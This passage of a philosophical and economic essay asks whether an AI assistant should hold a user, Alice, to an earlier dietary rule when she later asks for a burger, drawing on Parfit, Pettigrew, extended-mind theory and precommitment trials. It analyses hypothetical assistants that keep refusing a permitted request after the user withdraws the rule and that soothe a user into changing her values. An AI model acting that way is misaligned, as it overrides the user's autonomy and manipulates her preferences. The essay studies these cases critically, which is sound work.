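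Bratman discusses a similar case. In the morning you resolve to have only one drink at a party, knowing that once there you will think it better to drink more, and that you will regret it afterward if you do. If you keep the resolution, you act against your judgment at the time, which people normally regard as a failure of self-governance. If you drop it, you break the continuity of plans that governing yourself over time requires.

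He finds it hard to explain why the resolution should win if the only things to consider are the resolution and your present evaluation. So he adds that you may also care about governing your own life over time. That concern can shift your standpoint, and then your evaluation, toward stopping at one drink, although other things you care about can outweigh it. Whether the rule represents Alice's standpoint therefore depends partly on how much she cares tonight about keeping to her own plans, and this is true whether the rule is stored in her brain or on a server.

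Still, the argument for the present wish is partly right. Holton describes willpower as a faculty that people actively use and can stop using. He compares resisting temptation to squeezing a handgrip exerciser, which most people let go of before their muscles fail because holding on has become too unpleasant. In another of his examples, a man resolves to have no wine with dinner, knows that he could resist, and decides to have it anyway. His resolution could have made it harder to give in, but it could not stop him once he had decided.

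An assistant that keeps refusing after Alice has abandoned her resolution does something an ordinary resolution cannot. The parity principle therefore supports only a limited role for the assistant. As part of her mind, it may remind her of the rule at the right moment and make her work a little to override it, but it may not veto her decision. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's distinction between extenders and collaborators supports the same conclusion, since a system that decides for itself when to keep refusing is hardly an extender.

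If the assistant holds out against Alice's present wishes, it is more like the mast Ulysses had himself tied to so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Bratman calls this successful self-management but not self-governance, because the ropes keep Ulysses from governing himself while the Sirens call. Alice might have good reason to ask for this kind of restraint. But then the reason to refuse her is her earlier request, which would be just as strong a reason if the assistant were not part of her mind.

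Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, argue that people control procrastination through a distributed will that depends on social scaffolding. Someone who accepts this might call the assistant's refusal an exercise of Alice's own willpower. That description is plausible while she is relying on the assistant to help her resist, but much less so once she is swearing at it and looking for another app.

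### What happens when the user rejects the record

Both arguments assume that the rule is part of Alice's mind during the disagreement. Yet one of the conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind was that he automatically endorses what he reads in it. If Alice reads her rule and rejects it, the rule may stop being part of her mind just when the conflict arises, and then neither argument would apply.

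How serious this is depends on what she rejects. If she says "I never told you that", she no longer trusts the record, and automatic endorsement has failed. If she says "I did say that, but I've changed my mind", she accepts the record as accurate but withdraws the commitment. If she says "I know, I know, just order it", she may be neither disputing the record nor withdrawing the commitment. Jaffro (2022), in *Weakness and the Memory of Resolutions*, asks what kind or degree of memory people need to stick to their resolutions, and an accurate record is evidently not enough.

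A related worry is that a tool is part of the user's mind only while the user doesn't notice it, as a practiced writer doesn't notice a pen. An assistant that refuses an order is very noticeable, so it would not count. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, deny that whether a user notices something can settle whether it is part of the mind. Resolutions give their view some support, since they are part of a person's mind even though people notice them most when they are hard to keep.

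The best reply to the difficulty is that endorsement is a standing disposition. Alice may still endorse her rule in general when she rejects it on one Friday evening, just as a punctual person who is late once is still punctual. Bratman's account of intention fits this reply, although he does not discuss stored records, because he treats a disposition to resist reconsideration as a defining feature of intentions. If Alice keeps to her rule for three months, overrides it once, and is glad to have it again the next morning, it is natural to say that she had the rule all along.

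This reply explains how the rule can remain part of Alice's mind through a lapse, but it doesn't establish whether this is a lapse. People can end a resolution simply by deciding to, though they can't stop being punctual just by announcing it. "Disregard what I said" might be a single failure of a disposition that Alice still has, or it might be the act that ends it. The assistant can't know whether the rule is still part of her mind without knowing whether she has changed her mind. Since that is the question in dispute, extension can't settle it.

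Alice could try adding a rule that the assistant should ignore any withdrawal she makes while hungry. Holton's later account of resolutions has a similar structure. It pairs an intention to act with a second-order intention about that intention, and the pair is supposed to block judgment shift. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that this does not keep temptation out. If Alice can convince herself when hungry that one burger is fine, she can presumably convince herself that tonight is an exception to the backup rule too. Hunger doesn't change the text on the server, which gives it an advantage over a resolution in her head. But this makes it different from her other mental states, so it is an odd reason for counting it as one of them.

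### Interfering with a stored commitment

Extension may matter more for what other people can do to Alice's rule. Carter and Palermos argue in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* that intentionally compromising a person's device plausibly counts as personal assault if the device is properly integrated. They reason that intentionally harming a part of a person responsible for her mental and other faculties is personal assault, and that properly integrated outside devices can partly make up those faculties. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that, if the extended mind hypothesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

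Carter and Palermos's clearest case is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born unable to see colors and has a device attached to his skull that turns them into sounds. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull the device off. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that the officers had damaged it and scrambled his sense of color without touching the rest of his body. It seems wrong to treat that as mere property damage.

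Alice's case is less clear, because Carter and Palermos set a stricter test for extension than the conditions applied to Otto's notebook. They require continuous two-way interaction between the person and the device. This excludes phone numbers on a SIM card and items on a shopping list, which influence the user but don't change in response to the user's thinking. One stored sentence about fast food looks rather like an item on a shopping list. Alice would have a better claim that the assistant is part of her mind if she had planned her meals with it for months, correcting its suggestions and changing her habits in response. Carter and Palermos make a similar contrast when they describe a hacker disabling two people's laptops, one new and one that its owner has spent years adapting to the way he works. They count only the second attack as an assault.

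Carter and Palermos argue that being able to replace a device only moves the problem to the online accounts where people keep their backups, and that companies may owe users more than the companies have assumed. Alice's rule is stored in such an account, so a company could delete it, edit it, or withhold it when she orders dinner. If the rule is part of her mind, deleting it is like making her forget a resolution. Editing it is arguably worse, because she could go on trusting a milder rule that she never made. Withholding it leaves the record intact but may have the same effect on her dinner as deleting it.

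These comparisons go further than Carter and Palermos do. Their argument would not cover a failed search or a careless update, because assault requires intention. Since extended cognition is itself disputed, they conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration. Palermos's later book, *Cyborg Rights*, extends the argument to mental privacy and integrity. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, worries that rethinking these concepts could lead to an "undue assimilation". It would be strange to treat the loss of one dietary note as a small brain injury. But someone who denies that the self extends need not dismiss the whole idea. Harris allows that the hybrid of a person and her device might be the victim of an assault even if the human being is not.

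If the assistant is part of Alice's mind, she may therefore have a complaint against a company that tampers with her rule without asking, and also against one that refuses to let her delete it, since both take away her control over part of her mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that nobody should interfere with extended minds without permission. But months ago Alice gave the assistant permission to refuse her, and tonight she is trying to withdraw it. Whether that permission still counts depends on whether her past wishes have any authority over her present ones, a question Derek Parfit raised about past desires in general.

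## The authority of past, present and considered wishes

Between the ages of 7 and 24, Derek Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He did later lose the desire, although he thought no less of poetry than before. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks whether his earlier desire gives him a reason to write poems.

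Most people would say it doesn't. Carroll and colleagues adapt the case to an AI assistant that could motivate a man called Derek to pursue his great ambition of being a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that gave full authority to old ambitions would push him into that life. Alice's rule about fast food is somewhat like the boy's ambition, because she too wanted something for a later self who might not want it.

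### Desires that expire and desires that don't

Some desires stop mattering once you no longer have them. If you want to go swimming when the moon rises, you probably want to swim only if you still feel like it then. Parfit describes such a desire as conditional on its own persistence. Many desires are like this because people expect satisfaction from fulfilling them, and there is little satisfaction in getting something you no longer want.

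Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, while knowing that they will never meet again and that his interest will fade. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares by then. People's wishes about what happens after their death can't depend on their still having those wishes then, at least if they expect no afterlife.

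If Alice asks her assistant on Monday to order Thai food on Friday, and by Friday she no longer wants it, the assistant has no reason to order it. But she made her rule for evenings when she would not feel like following it, so its authority can't depend on her wanting to follow it then. It may well depend on something else, such as her still caring about her health.

Parfit once wanted to be a poet, and this ambition was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He uses it against the theory that a rational person does whatever best fulfills all her desires over her whole life. If the theory counts past desires, Parfit has a strong reason to write poems that he no longer wants to write. If it ignores them because they are past, it treats a desire's timing as relevant, and its defenders need another reason why future desires should count as much as present ones.

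The case for present wishes is strongest where a desire rests on a value judgment. Someone who has stopped believing a claim can't go on treating it as true because she used to believe it, and Parfit thinks that people must likewise give priority to the values they now accept. This holds even for someone who expects to grow wiser, because if she can already predict her wiser view, she has in effect adopted it. So if Alice has decided that the diet isn't worth the misery, she can rationally ignore her old wish to stick to it. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for the broader thesis that people have no reason to fulfill desires they no longer care about, but the narrower claim about rejected values is harder to deny.

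Deathbed conversions are a problem for the view that only present wishes count. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Bill, who has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. The view implies that he should call one, and many people dislike that conclusion.

Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values have probably not changed, and that terror is interfering with the usual connection between his values and his actions. Tempted people feel pulled in two directions, which would be odd if their values had switched. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who visits the Vatican, looks at Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day, and finds God. She is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home and asks for a priest. Few people would object to calling one, because her values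 really have changed.

On this defense of present wishes, people should act on their present values, which may differ from what they are asking for. An assistant that followed it would lose the main advantage of serving present wishes, which is that the user has just typed them. Pettigrew is also asking what Bill himself should do. A nurse who accepted Pettigrew's account and therefore kept the priest out of the room would be doing something rather terrible, even if the account were correct.

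### A promise that the recipient tries to cancel

In Parfit's best-known case for an earlier commitment, a young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who remains as "only his corrupted later self."

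In middle age he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. Whether he can do so here depends on who he is and on how promises work:

| Can he release her? | Who is asking | Who can cancel a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The man she promised | The person who received it, if in sound mind |
| No, something is clouding his judgment | The man she promised, in no state to decide | The person who received it, if in sound mind |
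| No, he is a later self | Someone she never promised anything | Only the self who received it |
| No, he gave up the power to release her | The man she promised | Nobody, if its terms rule that out |

Parfit says that most people reject the last of these views. He gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order, but then tells them to disregard the first order and retreat. The troops should retreat. Alice's message to her assistant is almost the same as the general's second order, so by this reasoning the assistant should obey it.

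So if the wife thinks that her husband is of sound mind, she can refuse him only by regarding him as a later self. Parfit's theory of personal identity allows this. He holds that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity, and that psychological connections such as shared memories and character come in degrees. When these connections become weak enough, it can be natural to speak of a new self. The wife loves the young man she married, and she may sincerely feel that giving in would betray him. Parfit admits that people could abuse this way of talking, as when a robber says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, but he thinks others would see through it.

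If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, then, awkwardly, the young man gave away an inheritance that somebody else was going to receive. Parfit could reply that a change of ideals is like a death only in certain ways, so the wife's loyalty might be owed to the young man while the property belongs to the human being. That is possible, but someone then has to decide, for each right and duty, whether it attaches to the self or to the human being. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that living in Parfit's world might be far more difficult than he allows. Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagree over a similar problem about people with dementia.

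None of this supports holding Alice to her rule. She made it only a few months ago and has kept nearly all her memories and values since, so the assistant can't plausibly treat her as two selves. Her judgment isn't clearly clouded either. Parfit's examples are addiction, extreme stress or pain, and extraordinary temptation, and a burger on a Friday evening is an ordinary temptation. By his standards, she can probably release the assistant from the rule.

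Her best answer is that she meant to give up the power to cancel, and that people can sometimes do this. The Russian can't revoke the document he signed, whether or not he is still the same person, because the law requires his wife's consent. So an arrangement can bind someone against his later will, though this one relies on the law and not on anything about promises.

Pettigrew argues that past wishes can carry weight even without a promise. In one of his examples, Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped Roshni would go to university. After the grandmother dies, it seems reasonable for Roshni to give her hopes some weight. In another, Blandine gave up time with friends for years to practice music and to study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and took up physics, and now she has offers from both a band and a university. He argues that she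 ought to give some weight to the wishes of the past selves whose sacrifices benefited her.

One might object that the grandmother kept her hopes until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that each past self also kept its values for as long as it existed, but this convinces only people who already think of a person as a group of selves. Still, if months of dull salads have made Alice healthier, gratitude could give her some reason to respect that effort. She could give her past self's wishes some weight without having to follow them.

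### Counting every part of a life equally

Thomas Nagel opposed dividing a life up in this way. He argued that if you will have a reason to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, you have a reason to start learning it now, whether or not you want to. He understood prudence as recognizing that the present is only one time among others, and he thought that denying this reason treats the present as if it were more real than the rest of your life.

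This is persuasive about pleasure and pain. If Alice's diet will spare her a heart attack at sixty, the heart attack is no less bad for being years away. Parfit agrees that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future, and calls this an excellent argument against caring less about later pains, though he adds that a pain is no less painful for being someone else's either.

Values are harder to treat this way. In one of Nagel's own examples, a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Nagel says the young man could treat both sets of values as preferences and keep his options open, or he could be so convinced that the later values are worthless that he gives them no claim on him now. Parfit thinks strict neutrality would forbid the second response. Under it, the young man might have to avoid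 signing petitions in case they embarrassed his conservative middle-aged self, and he would have to give equal weight to values he finds contemptible.

At the other extreme, *Prudence and Perdurance* argues that reasons for action belong to short-lived "agent-stages" of a person rather than to the whole person. On that view, Alice's stage at dinner has its own reasons, and it would take a further argument to show that an earlier stage can bind it.

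Even if Nagel is right about Alice's health, neutrality doesn't give special authority to her rule. The rule is one wish from one part of her life, to be weighed against all the others, including thirty more years of wanting burgers. Parfit also says that in judging what is best for someone we shouldn't give greater weight to her present desires, but that it may still be wrong to override them, because that infringes her autonomy. So an assistant could be certain that the salad is better for Alice and still be wrong to refuse her the burger.

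### What a better-informed self would want

Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. One of his addicts craves a drug but also wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt thought that this second desire, when the addict identifies with it, is more truly his own. Alice may likewise want the burger and wish, at the same moment, that she could resist it. An assistant that served this second-order desire would side with her rule because of what she wants tonight, even though the burger may be her strongest desire, and would not need to appeal to her past.

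But sometimes the second-order desire is the one to distrust. Alice's wish not to want burgers might come from years of other people's remarks about her weight. Pettigrew gives the gentler example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, and thinks spending time with a funnier friend would change him. Agnes Callard's work on aspiration is about people trying to acquire values in this way. Giang's second-order preference matters, but Pettigrew rejects the proposal that such preferences alone should decide, because they would then override everything else a person values.

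Other philosophers appeal to an improved version of the person. As Norlin (1995) explains, full-information theories say that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, her situation and the ways her life might go. In Peter Railton's version, her good depends on what this improved self would want the actual person to want. The difference matters because the two selves have different needs. A perfectly self-controlled Alice could limit herself to one burger a fortnight, so she might order one. But she might advise the actual Alice not to, knowing that the actual Alice would soon go back for another.

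Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a goal for a superintelligent AI, which would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it did and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act on these wishes to the extent that most people would share them. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but Arbital notes that people might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

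For a single user, the AI would not need agreement between people, but the condition of better self-control raises a different problem. The dispute is over whether Alice should exercise self-control tonight, so assuming that her improved self has more of it already partly favors the rule. *On the limits of idealized values* lists other kinds of idealization, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, and negotiation between representatives of different perspectives. These could well produce different advice about dinner, and Alice has not chosen between them.

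David Sobel argues that there are too many possible advisers. A person's outlook changes over time, so a fully informed Alice of thirty and a fully informed Alice of sixty may disagree. Full information is also supposed to include knowing what different lives are like from the inside, and no single mind can easily combine all of this knowledge. An adviser who has lived in many societies can't also have the outlook of someone who has known only one village. Sobel also worries that a vastly improved adviser might see the actual person's life as most of us would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

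Connie Rosati objects that even if there were a single fully informed Alice, the actual Alice could still ask why that adviser's views should have authority for her, since a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Full-information theories construct the adviser from a person's current motives, which may conflict with her ideal of the kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can count among her motives, so the adviser would take them into account. Alice might still find the resulting advice alien, even if it reflected her ideals.

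These objections are strongest against theories that define a person's good by the adviser's wishes. An assistant could use the idea more modestly, to estimate what Alice cares about. It can guess that she would want to know about her new test results before deciding, or that she would decide better after a snack, without imagining a perfect Alice. The further it goes beyond small corrections like these, the more its guess reflects the views of whoever designed the idealization.

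### Choices that change the chooser

Reflection may not produce a stable answer if the choice itself will change the person's values. Pettigrew struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He valued his time with friends, but he had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their children more. His essay *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), which summarizes his view, explains that L. A. Paul calls such experiences personally transformative. Even if he were equally calm and informed both times, Pettigrew might prefer to stay childless before adopting a child and be unable to imagine preferring it afterward.

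Paul also argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned beforehand, including what the experience is like for them. Someone deciding whether to have a child could consult surveys of parents, but Paul thinks that relying on the surveys means deferring to other people's values, which would make the choice inauthentic. Pettigrew replies that the person deciding can use such evidence to form justified estimates of their own future values. Paul's objection also applies to an assistant that predicts its user's wishes from data about similar people, and Pettigrew's reply seems right only if the data are relevant to that user.

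Asking which option a person will be glad of doesn't always settle what he should do, because he may prefer the alternative whichever he chooses. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he doesn't. Bykvist argues that how you would feel about a life if you didn't lead it is irrelevant to what you should do. So the fact that this man would wish he were married if he stayed single is no reason for him to marry.

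Pettigrew supports a similar conclusion with an example about two pills. The first makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes you hate both, though you hate the ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by ice cream. Either way you will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, yet the first option is obviously better, because you will be eating something you love.

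Being glad of a change afterward is an even less reliable test when someone else caused it. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge afterward only because it altered their values. Alice would likewise approve of the assistant that soothed her out of her health worries.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes that the present self should choose on behalf of all a person's selves, past, present and future. Each self puts a value on the outcome, and the chooser takes a weighted average:

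overall value = (w₁ × value to past self) + (w₂ × value to present self) + (w₃ × value to future self)

The three weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the chooser multiplies each possibility's overall value by the probability she now gives it and adds the results.

His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation would be worth 6 to her at every stage of her life. Police work is worth 2 to both her past and present selves, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But the training would change her values, and the job would be worth 18 to her once she had it. If her future self has a weight of w, police work has an overall value of 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w, which is greater than 6 when w is more than a quarter.

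| Weight on future self | Police | Conservation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (all selves equal) | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 1/4 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 1/5 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |

Aneri and the two jobs are the same in every row. The calculation also assumes that her future self's 18 is on the same scale as her present self's 6. If her future self just uses bigger numbers, and police work should count as 9 rather than 18, then her future self's weight has to exceed four sevenths before police work wins. Pettigrew spends a chapter on how to make such comparisons, which some philosophers think are impossible.

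The case of the soothing assistant could have the same numbers as Aneri's. Suppose keeping to her diet is worth 6 to Alice in the past, present and future, while eating badly is worth 2 to her in the past and present but would be worth 18 once she had stopped worrying. If all three times get equal weight, the assistant should soothe her. Pettigrew calls the general problem the Stoic objection. Equal weights can imply that people in an oppressive society should learn to like it, even when they could have made it less oppressive.

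He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present self's. This would help protect Alice from an assistant that tries to make her easier to please. It would also give her old rule less weight after a real change of mind, because her values would have moved away from those of the past self who made it. If Pettigrew is right about temptation, her values don't move during a lapse, so the rule would keep its weight.

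Pettigrew presents these as considerations for setting the weights and finds few strict requirements of rationality. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory therefore gives limited practical guidance. She discusses Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, though he expects that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money, since his present values deserve more weight. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend the money on portraits but will later prefer charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit it to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight, because her later values are morally better.

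The same reversal applies to Parfit's Russian. If a greedy young landowner made his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, few people would admire her for refusing him when he later became generous. So some of the original story's appeal comes from the young man's generosity, and the fact that he spoke first may matter less than it seemed. Alice's choice of dinner involves no such moral difference.

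Fernando has one advantage over the Russian, who needed his wife to keep her word for years. Fernando can't leave his pension scheme once he has signed up, so nobody has to decide in his old age how much weight to give his younger self's wishes.

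## Why people bind themselves in advance, and how well it works

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear them and survive. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to add more ropes if he asks them to let him go. When the singing starts, he signals them to free him, but they add more ropes and the ship gets past.

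This is the standard example of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices or making some of them less attractive. Fernando does it when he signs away a tenth of his pension, and Alice tried to with her rule about fast food. But unlike Ulysses's sailors, who had wax in their ears and couldn't hear him ask to be released, Alice's assistant reads everything she types, including any request to drop the rule.

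In economics, the subject goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz asked when someone who plans her future spending will still want to follow the plan later, if nothing unexpected happens. In general, she will want to only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, meaning that each extra day of delay reduces a thing's value by the same proportion. Otherwise, she will want to abandon the plan even though she has learned nothing new.

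Someone who sees this coming can precommit. If she can't, Strotz recommends "consistent planning", or choosing the best plan she will actually follow. For example, Ulysses could have taken another route and missed the song. Alice could accept that she will have a burger on Friday and eat a light lunch.

### Present bias

Suppose that a burger is worth 4 to Alice while she eats it and costs her 6 the next day, in discomfort and worry about her cholesterol. Suppose also that she multiplies everything later than today by 0.5. On Thursday, the pleasure and the cost of a Friday burger are both in the future, so she halves both:

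0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1

On Friday evening the pleasure is immediate, and she halves only the cost:

4 − (0.5 × 6) = +1

So she refuses the burger in advance but accepts it when it is in front of her. Economists call this present bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the model that applies a single multiplier to everything after today, and David Laibson popularized it in the 1990s.

Impatience alone would not produce the reversal. If Alice halved the value of things with each day of delay, the burger would be worth (0.5 × 4) − (0.25 × 6) = +0.5 on Thursday and +1 on Friday. She would be very short-sighted, but she would want the burger on both days, so she would have no use for a rule.

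If Alice has present bias, she should be willing on Thursday to pay something to have the burger refused on Friday. Someone without present bias should pay nothing for a restriction that brings no other benefit, so economists treat demand for such restrictions as evidence that people have self-control problems and know it.

### Planners, doers and rival selves

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without directly addressing self-control. Their theory divides a person into a farsighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner resembles the owner of a firm with selfish managers. She can change the doers' incentives, for instance by making burgers expensive, or impose rules that limit their choices. The planner has no pleasures of her own and cares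 only about how well the doers fare over time, so the tempted doer's enjoyment counts in her decision.

Thomas Schelling, known for his work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, was less inclined to put one side in charge. In 1978 he coined the word "egonomics" for the art of managing oneself as if one were dealing with another person. People put the alarm clock across the room, for example, so that their sleepy selves have to get up to turn it off. Schelling also described a Denver clinic where cocaine addicts could write a letter confessing their drug use, which the clinic would send to someone they feared, such as an employer, if they relapsed. These tactics treat the later self as an opponent, and an opponent can respond. The hungry Alice who types "the usual from the place on the corner" may be avoiding the words that would trigger her rule.

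In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster defined binding oneself as making one decision to increase the chance of carrying out another later. He required the earlier decision to work through some process in the outside world, so merely resolving to eat better doesn't count. By this definition, Alice's instruction to her assistant can bind her only if the assistant counts as part of the outside world. That fits the earlier conclusion that an assistant that refuses her is doing more than a part of her own mind could do.

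### The value of flexibility

If a burger is always worth 4, Alice should want the assistant to refuse every time. But one evening an old friend may be in town for a few hours and suggest the burger place, which makes the meal worth 10. Call the probability of such an evening p. Without a rule Alice always eats the burger, because even an ordinary one is worth +1 to her at the time. Seen a day ahead:

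- A special evening is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2.
- An ordinary evening is worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1.
- The average is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

A rule that always refuses is worth 0, so it is better than having no rule only if 3p − 1 is below zero, or p is below 1/3. If her friends visit more often than that, Alice should put up with the ordinary burgers.

It would be better still to refuse only on ordinary evenings, but only the later self knows which evenings are ordinary. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) centers its model on this problem. If an outsider could check, the earlier self could write the exception into the rule. Otherwise the later self can claim that every evening is special, so the earlier self has to choose which options to leave open, knowing that the later self will choose among them.

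They study saving, and find that the best arrangement always treats everyone above some level of claimed need alike. They reason that people who claim the most would spend more than their earlier selves could want in any circumstances, so letting them spend still more has no advantage. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave people free to choose above it. For Alice, the equivalent might be a limit of one burger a week, on an evening she chooses at the time.

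Another possibility is to make the burger costlier without ruling it out. A fine that Alice would pay the next day deters her on an ordinary evening if it is just over 2, because she halves it. A nuisance that she feels at once, such as a tedious wait, needs to be worth only just over 1. Neither would stop her on a special evening. If one evening in five is special, the arrangements compare like this:

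| Arrangement | Average value, seen a day ahead |
|---|---|
| No rule | −0.4 |
| Refusal every evening | 0 |
| Fine of just over 2, paid the next day | about +0.2 |
| Nuisance of just over 1, felt at once | about +0.3 |
| Refusal on ordinary evenings only | +0.4 |

The fine and the nuisance waste something on evenings when Alice was right to go out. Economists call this "money burning". Amador and colleagues concluded that it was unnecessary when there were only two possible levels of need, but Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, showed that it can be part of the best arrangement. The figures in the table depend on Alice knowing how strong her temptation will be, and people often misjudge this.

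### What field trials found

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer a savings account that customers could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the main difference. The bank made exceptions only for reasons an outsider could check, namely a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and it required documents in each case.

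The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. The survey included hypothetical questions about receiving money sooner or later. Women who were impatient about the near future but patient about the distant future were more likely to open an account, as the theory of present bias predicts. The pattern for men was similar but not statistically significant.

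After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among people assigned to the offer than among those the bank had left alone. This difference equaled about 81% of their savings before the offer, but the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. The bank had also sent marketers to encourage a third group to save in ordinary accounts, and the average difference from that group was not significant. There is stronger evidence that the offer increased the share of people whose savings grew by over 20%. That share was 10.1 percentage points higher than in the group left alone and 6.4 points higher than in the marketing group.

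Customers whose goal was to save a set amount could have cheated by borrowing the remainder from a friend for five minutes, withdrawing everything and paying the friend back. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that anyone did, so perhaps the rival selves Schelling described don't always exploit the loopholes open to them.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial with the same bank that is closer to Alice's case because it concerned a specific temptation. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. By the end, the average participant had deposited 553 pesos, roughly what six months of cigarettes would have cost.

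The researchers tested people again at twelve months, with little warning and no deposits at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom roughly 9% to 15% passed, depending on how one counts people who missed the test. That is a small number of people but a large relative improvement for an addiction that few smokers overcome. Two of the three researchers disclosed ties to stickK, a company that offers such contracts online.

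Another group of smokers received wallet-sized cards with pictures of diseased lungs, bad teeth and the like, which had little detectable effect. A year later, only 6% said they were actively using the cards. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes a reminder will be enough, though a picture of a lung is different from a record of one's own resolution.

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) compared two savings accounts among 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines. Some could open an account that restricted withdrawals. Others could open one that also required fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits, with a penalty for defaulting that they chose themselves. By their goal dates, people offered the stricter account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, while those offered the milder one had saved 148 pesos more.

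On these averages, stricter commitments work better. But *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* (Bai, Handel and colleagues, 2020) found no benefit in rural India. People with high blood pressure, or at high risk of it, could prepay for doctor's visits, which made each later visit cheaper or earned them some money back. Without a subsidy, 9.5% of people offered a fixed contract made at least one visit, compared with 9.9% of those who could choose how much to prepay and 8.9% of the control group. Blood pressure did not improve either.

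Averages also conceal how many of the people who sign up go on to fail. John compiled such figures for earlier trials, and together with the two later ones they look like this:

| Trial | Commitment on offer | Took it up | Fell short afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | No withdrawals before a goal | 28% | 50% made no deposit after the first |
| Giné and colleagues | Deposits lost if still smoking | 11% | 66% failed the six-month test |
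| John, milder account | No withdrawals before a goal | 42% | 79% made no deposit after the first |
| John, stricter account | Fixed deposits with a penalty | 27% | 55% defaulted |
| Bai and colleagues | Prepaid doctor's visits | 14% at full price, 26% to 39% with a subsidy | 62% to 77% made no visit |

Failing to keep a commitment isn't always a loss. Some of the smokers who failed the test said they had at least spent less on cigarettes, and most people who failed had stopped making deposits early, so they had less to lose. Results also vary by type of commitment. In another trial that John lists, 63% of people who staked money on never going 14 days without visiting the gym kept their pledge. J-PAL (2021), a research center that runs trials of anti-poverty programs, reviewed twelve trials of commitment savings and concluded that no single product suits everyone.

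Still, many people paid for a restriction and got nothing for it. Those who defaulted on John's stricter account lost about a day's wages, and more than half of them defaulted right after opening it. Most people either stopped at once or completed the plan, which John takes as evidence that bad luck wasn't the main cause of default. Bai and colleagues estimate that each visit people made under a fixed contract would have to be worth 115 rupees to them, nearly four times the normal fee, to make up for what the others lost.

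### Why people choose commitments that fail

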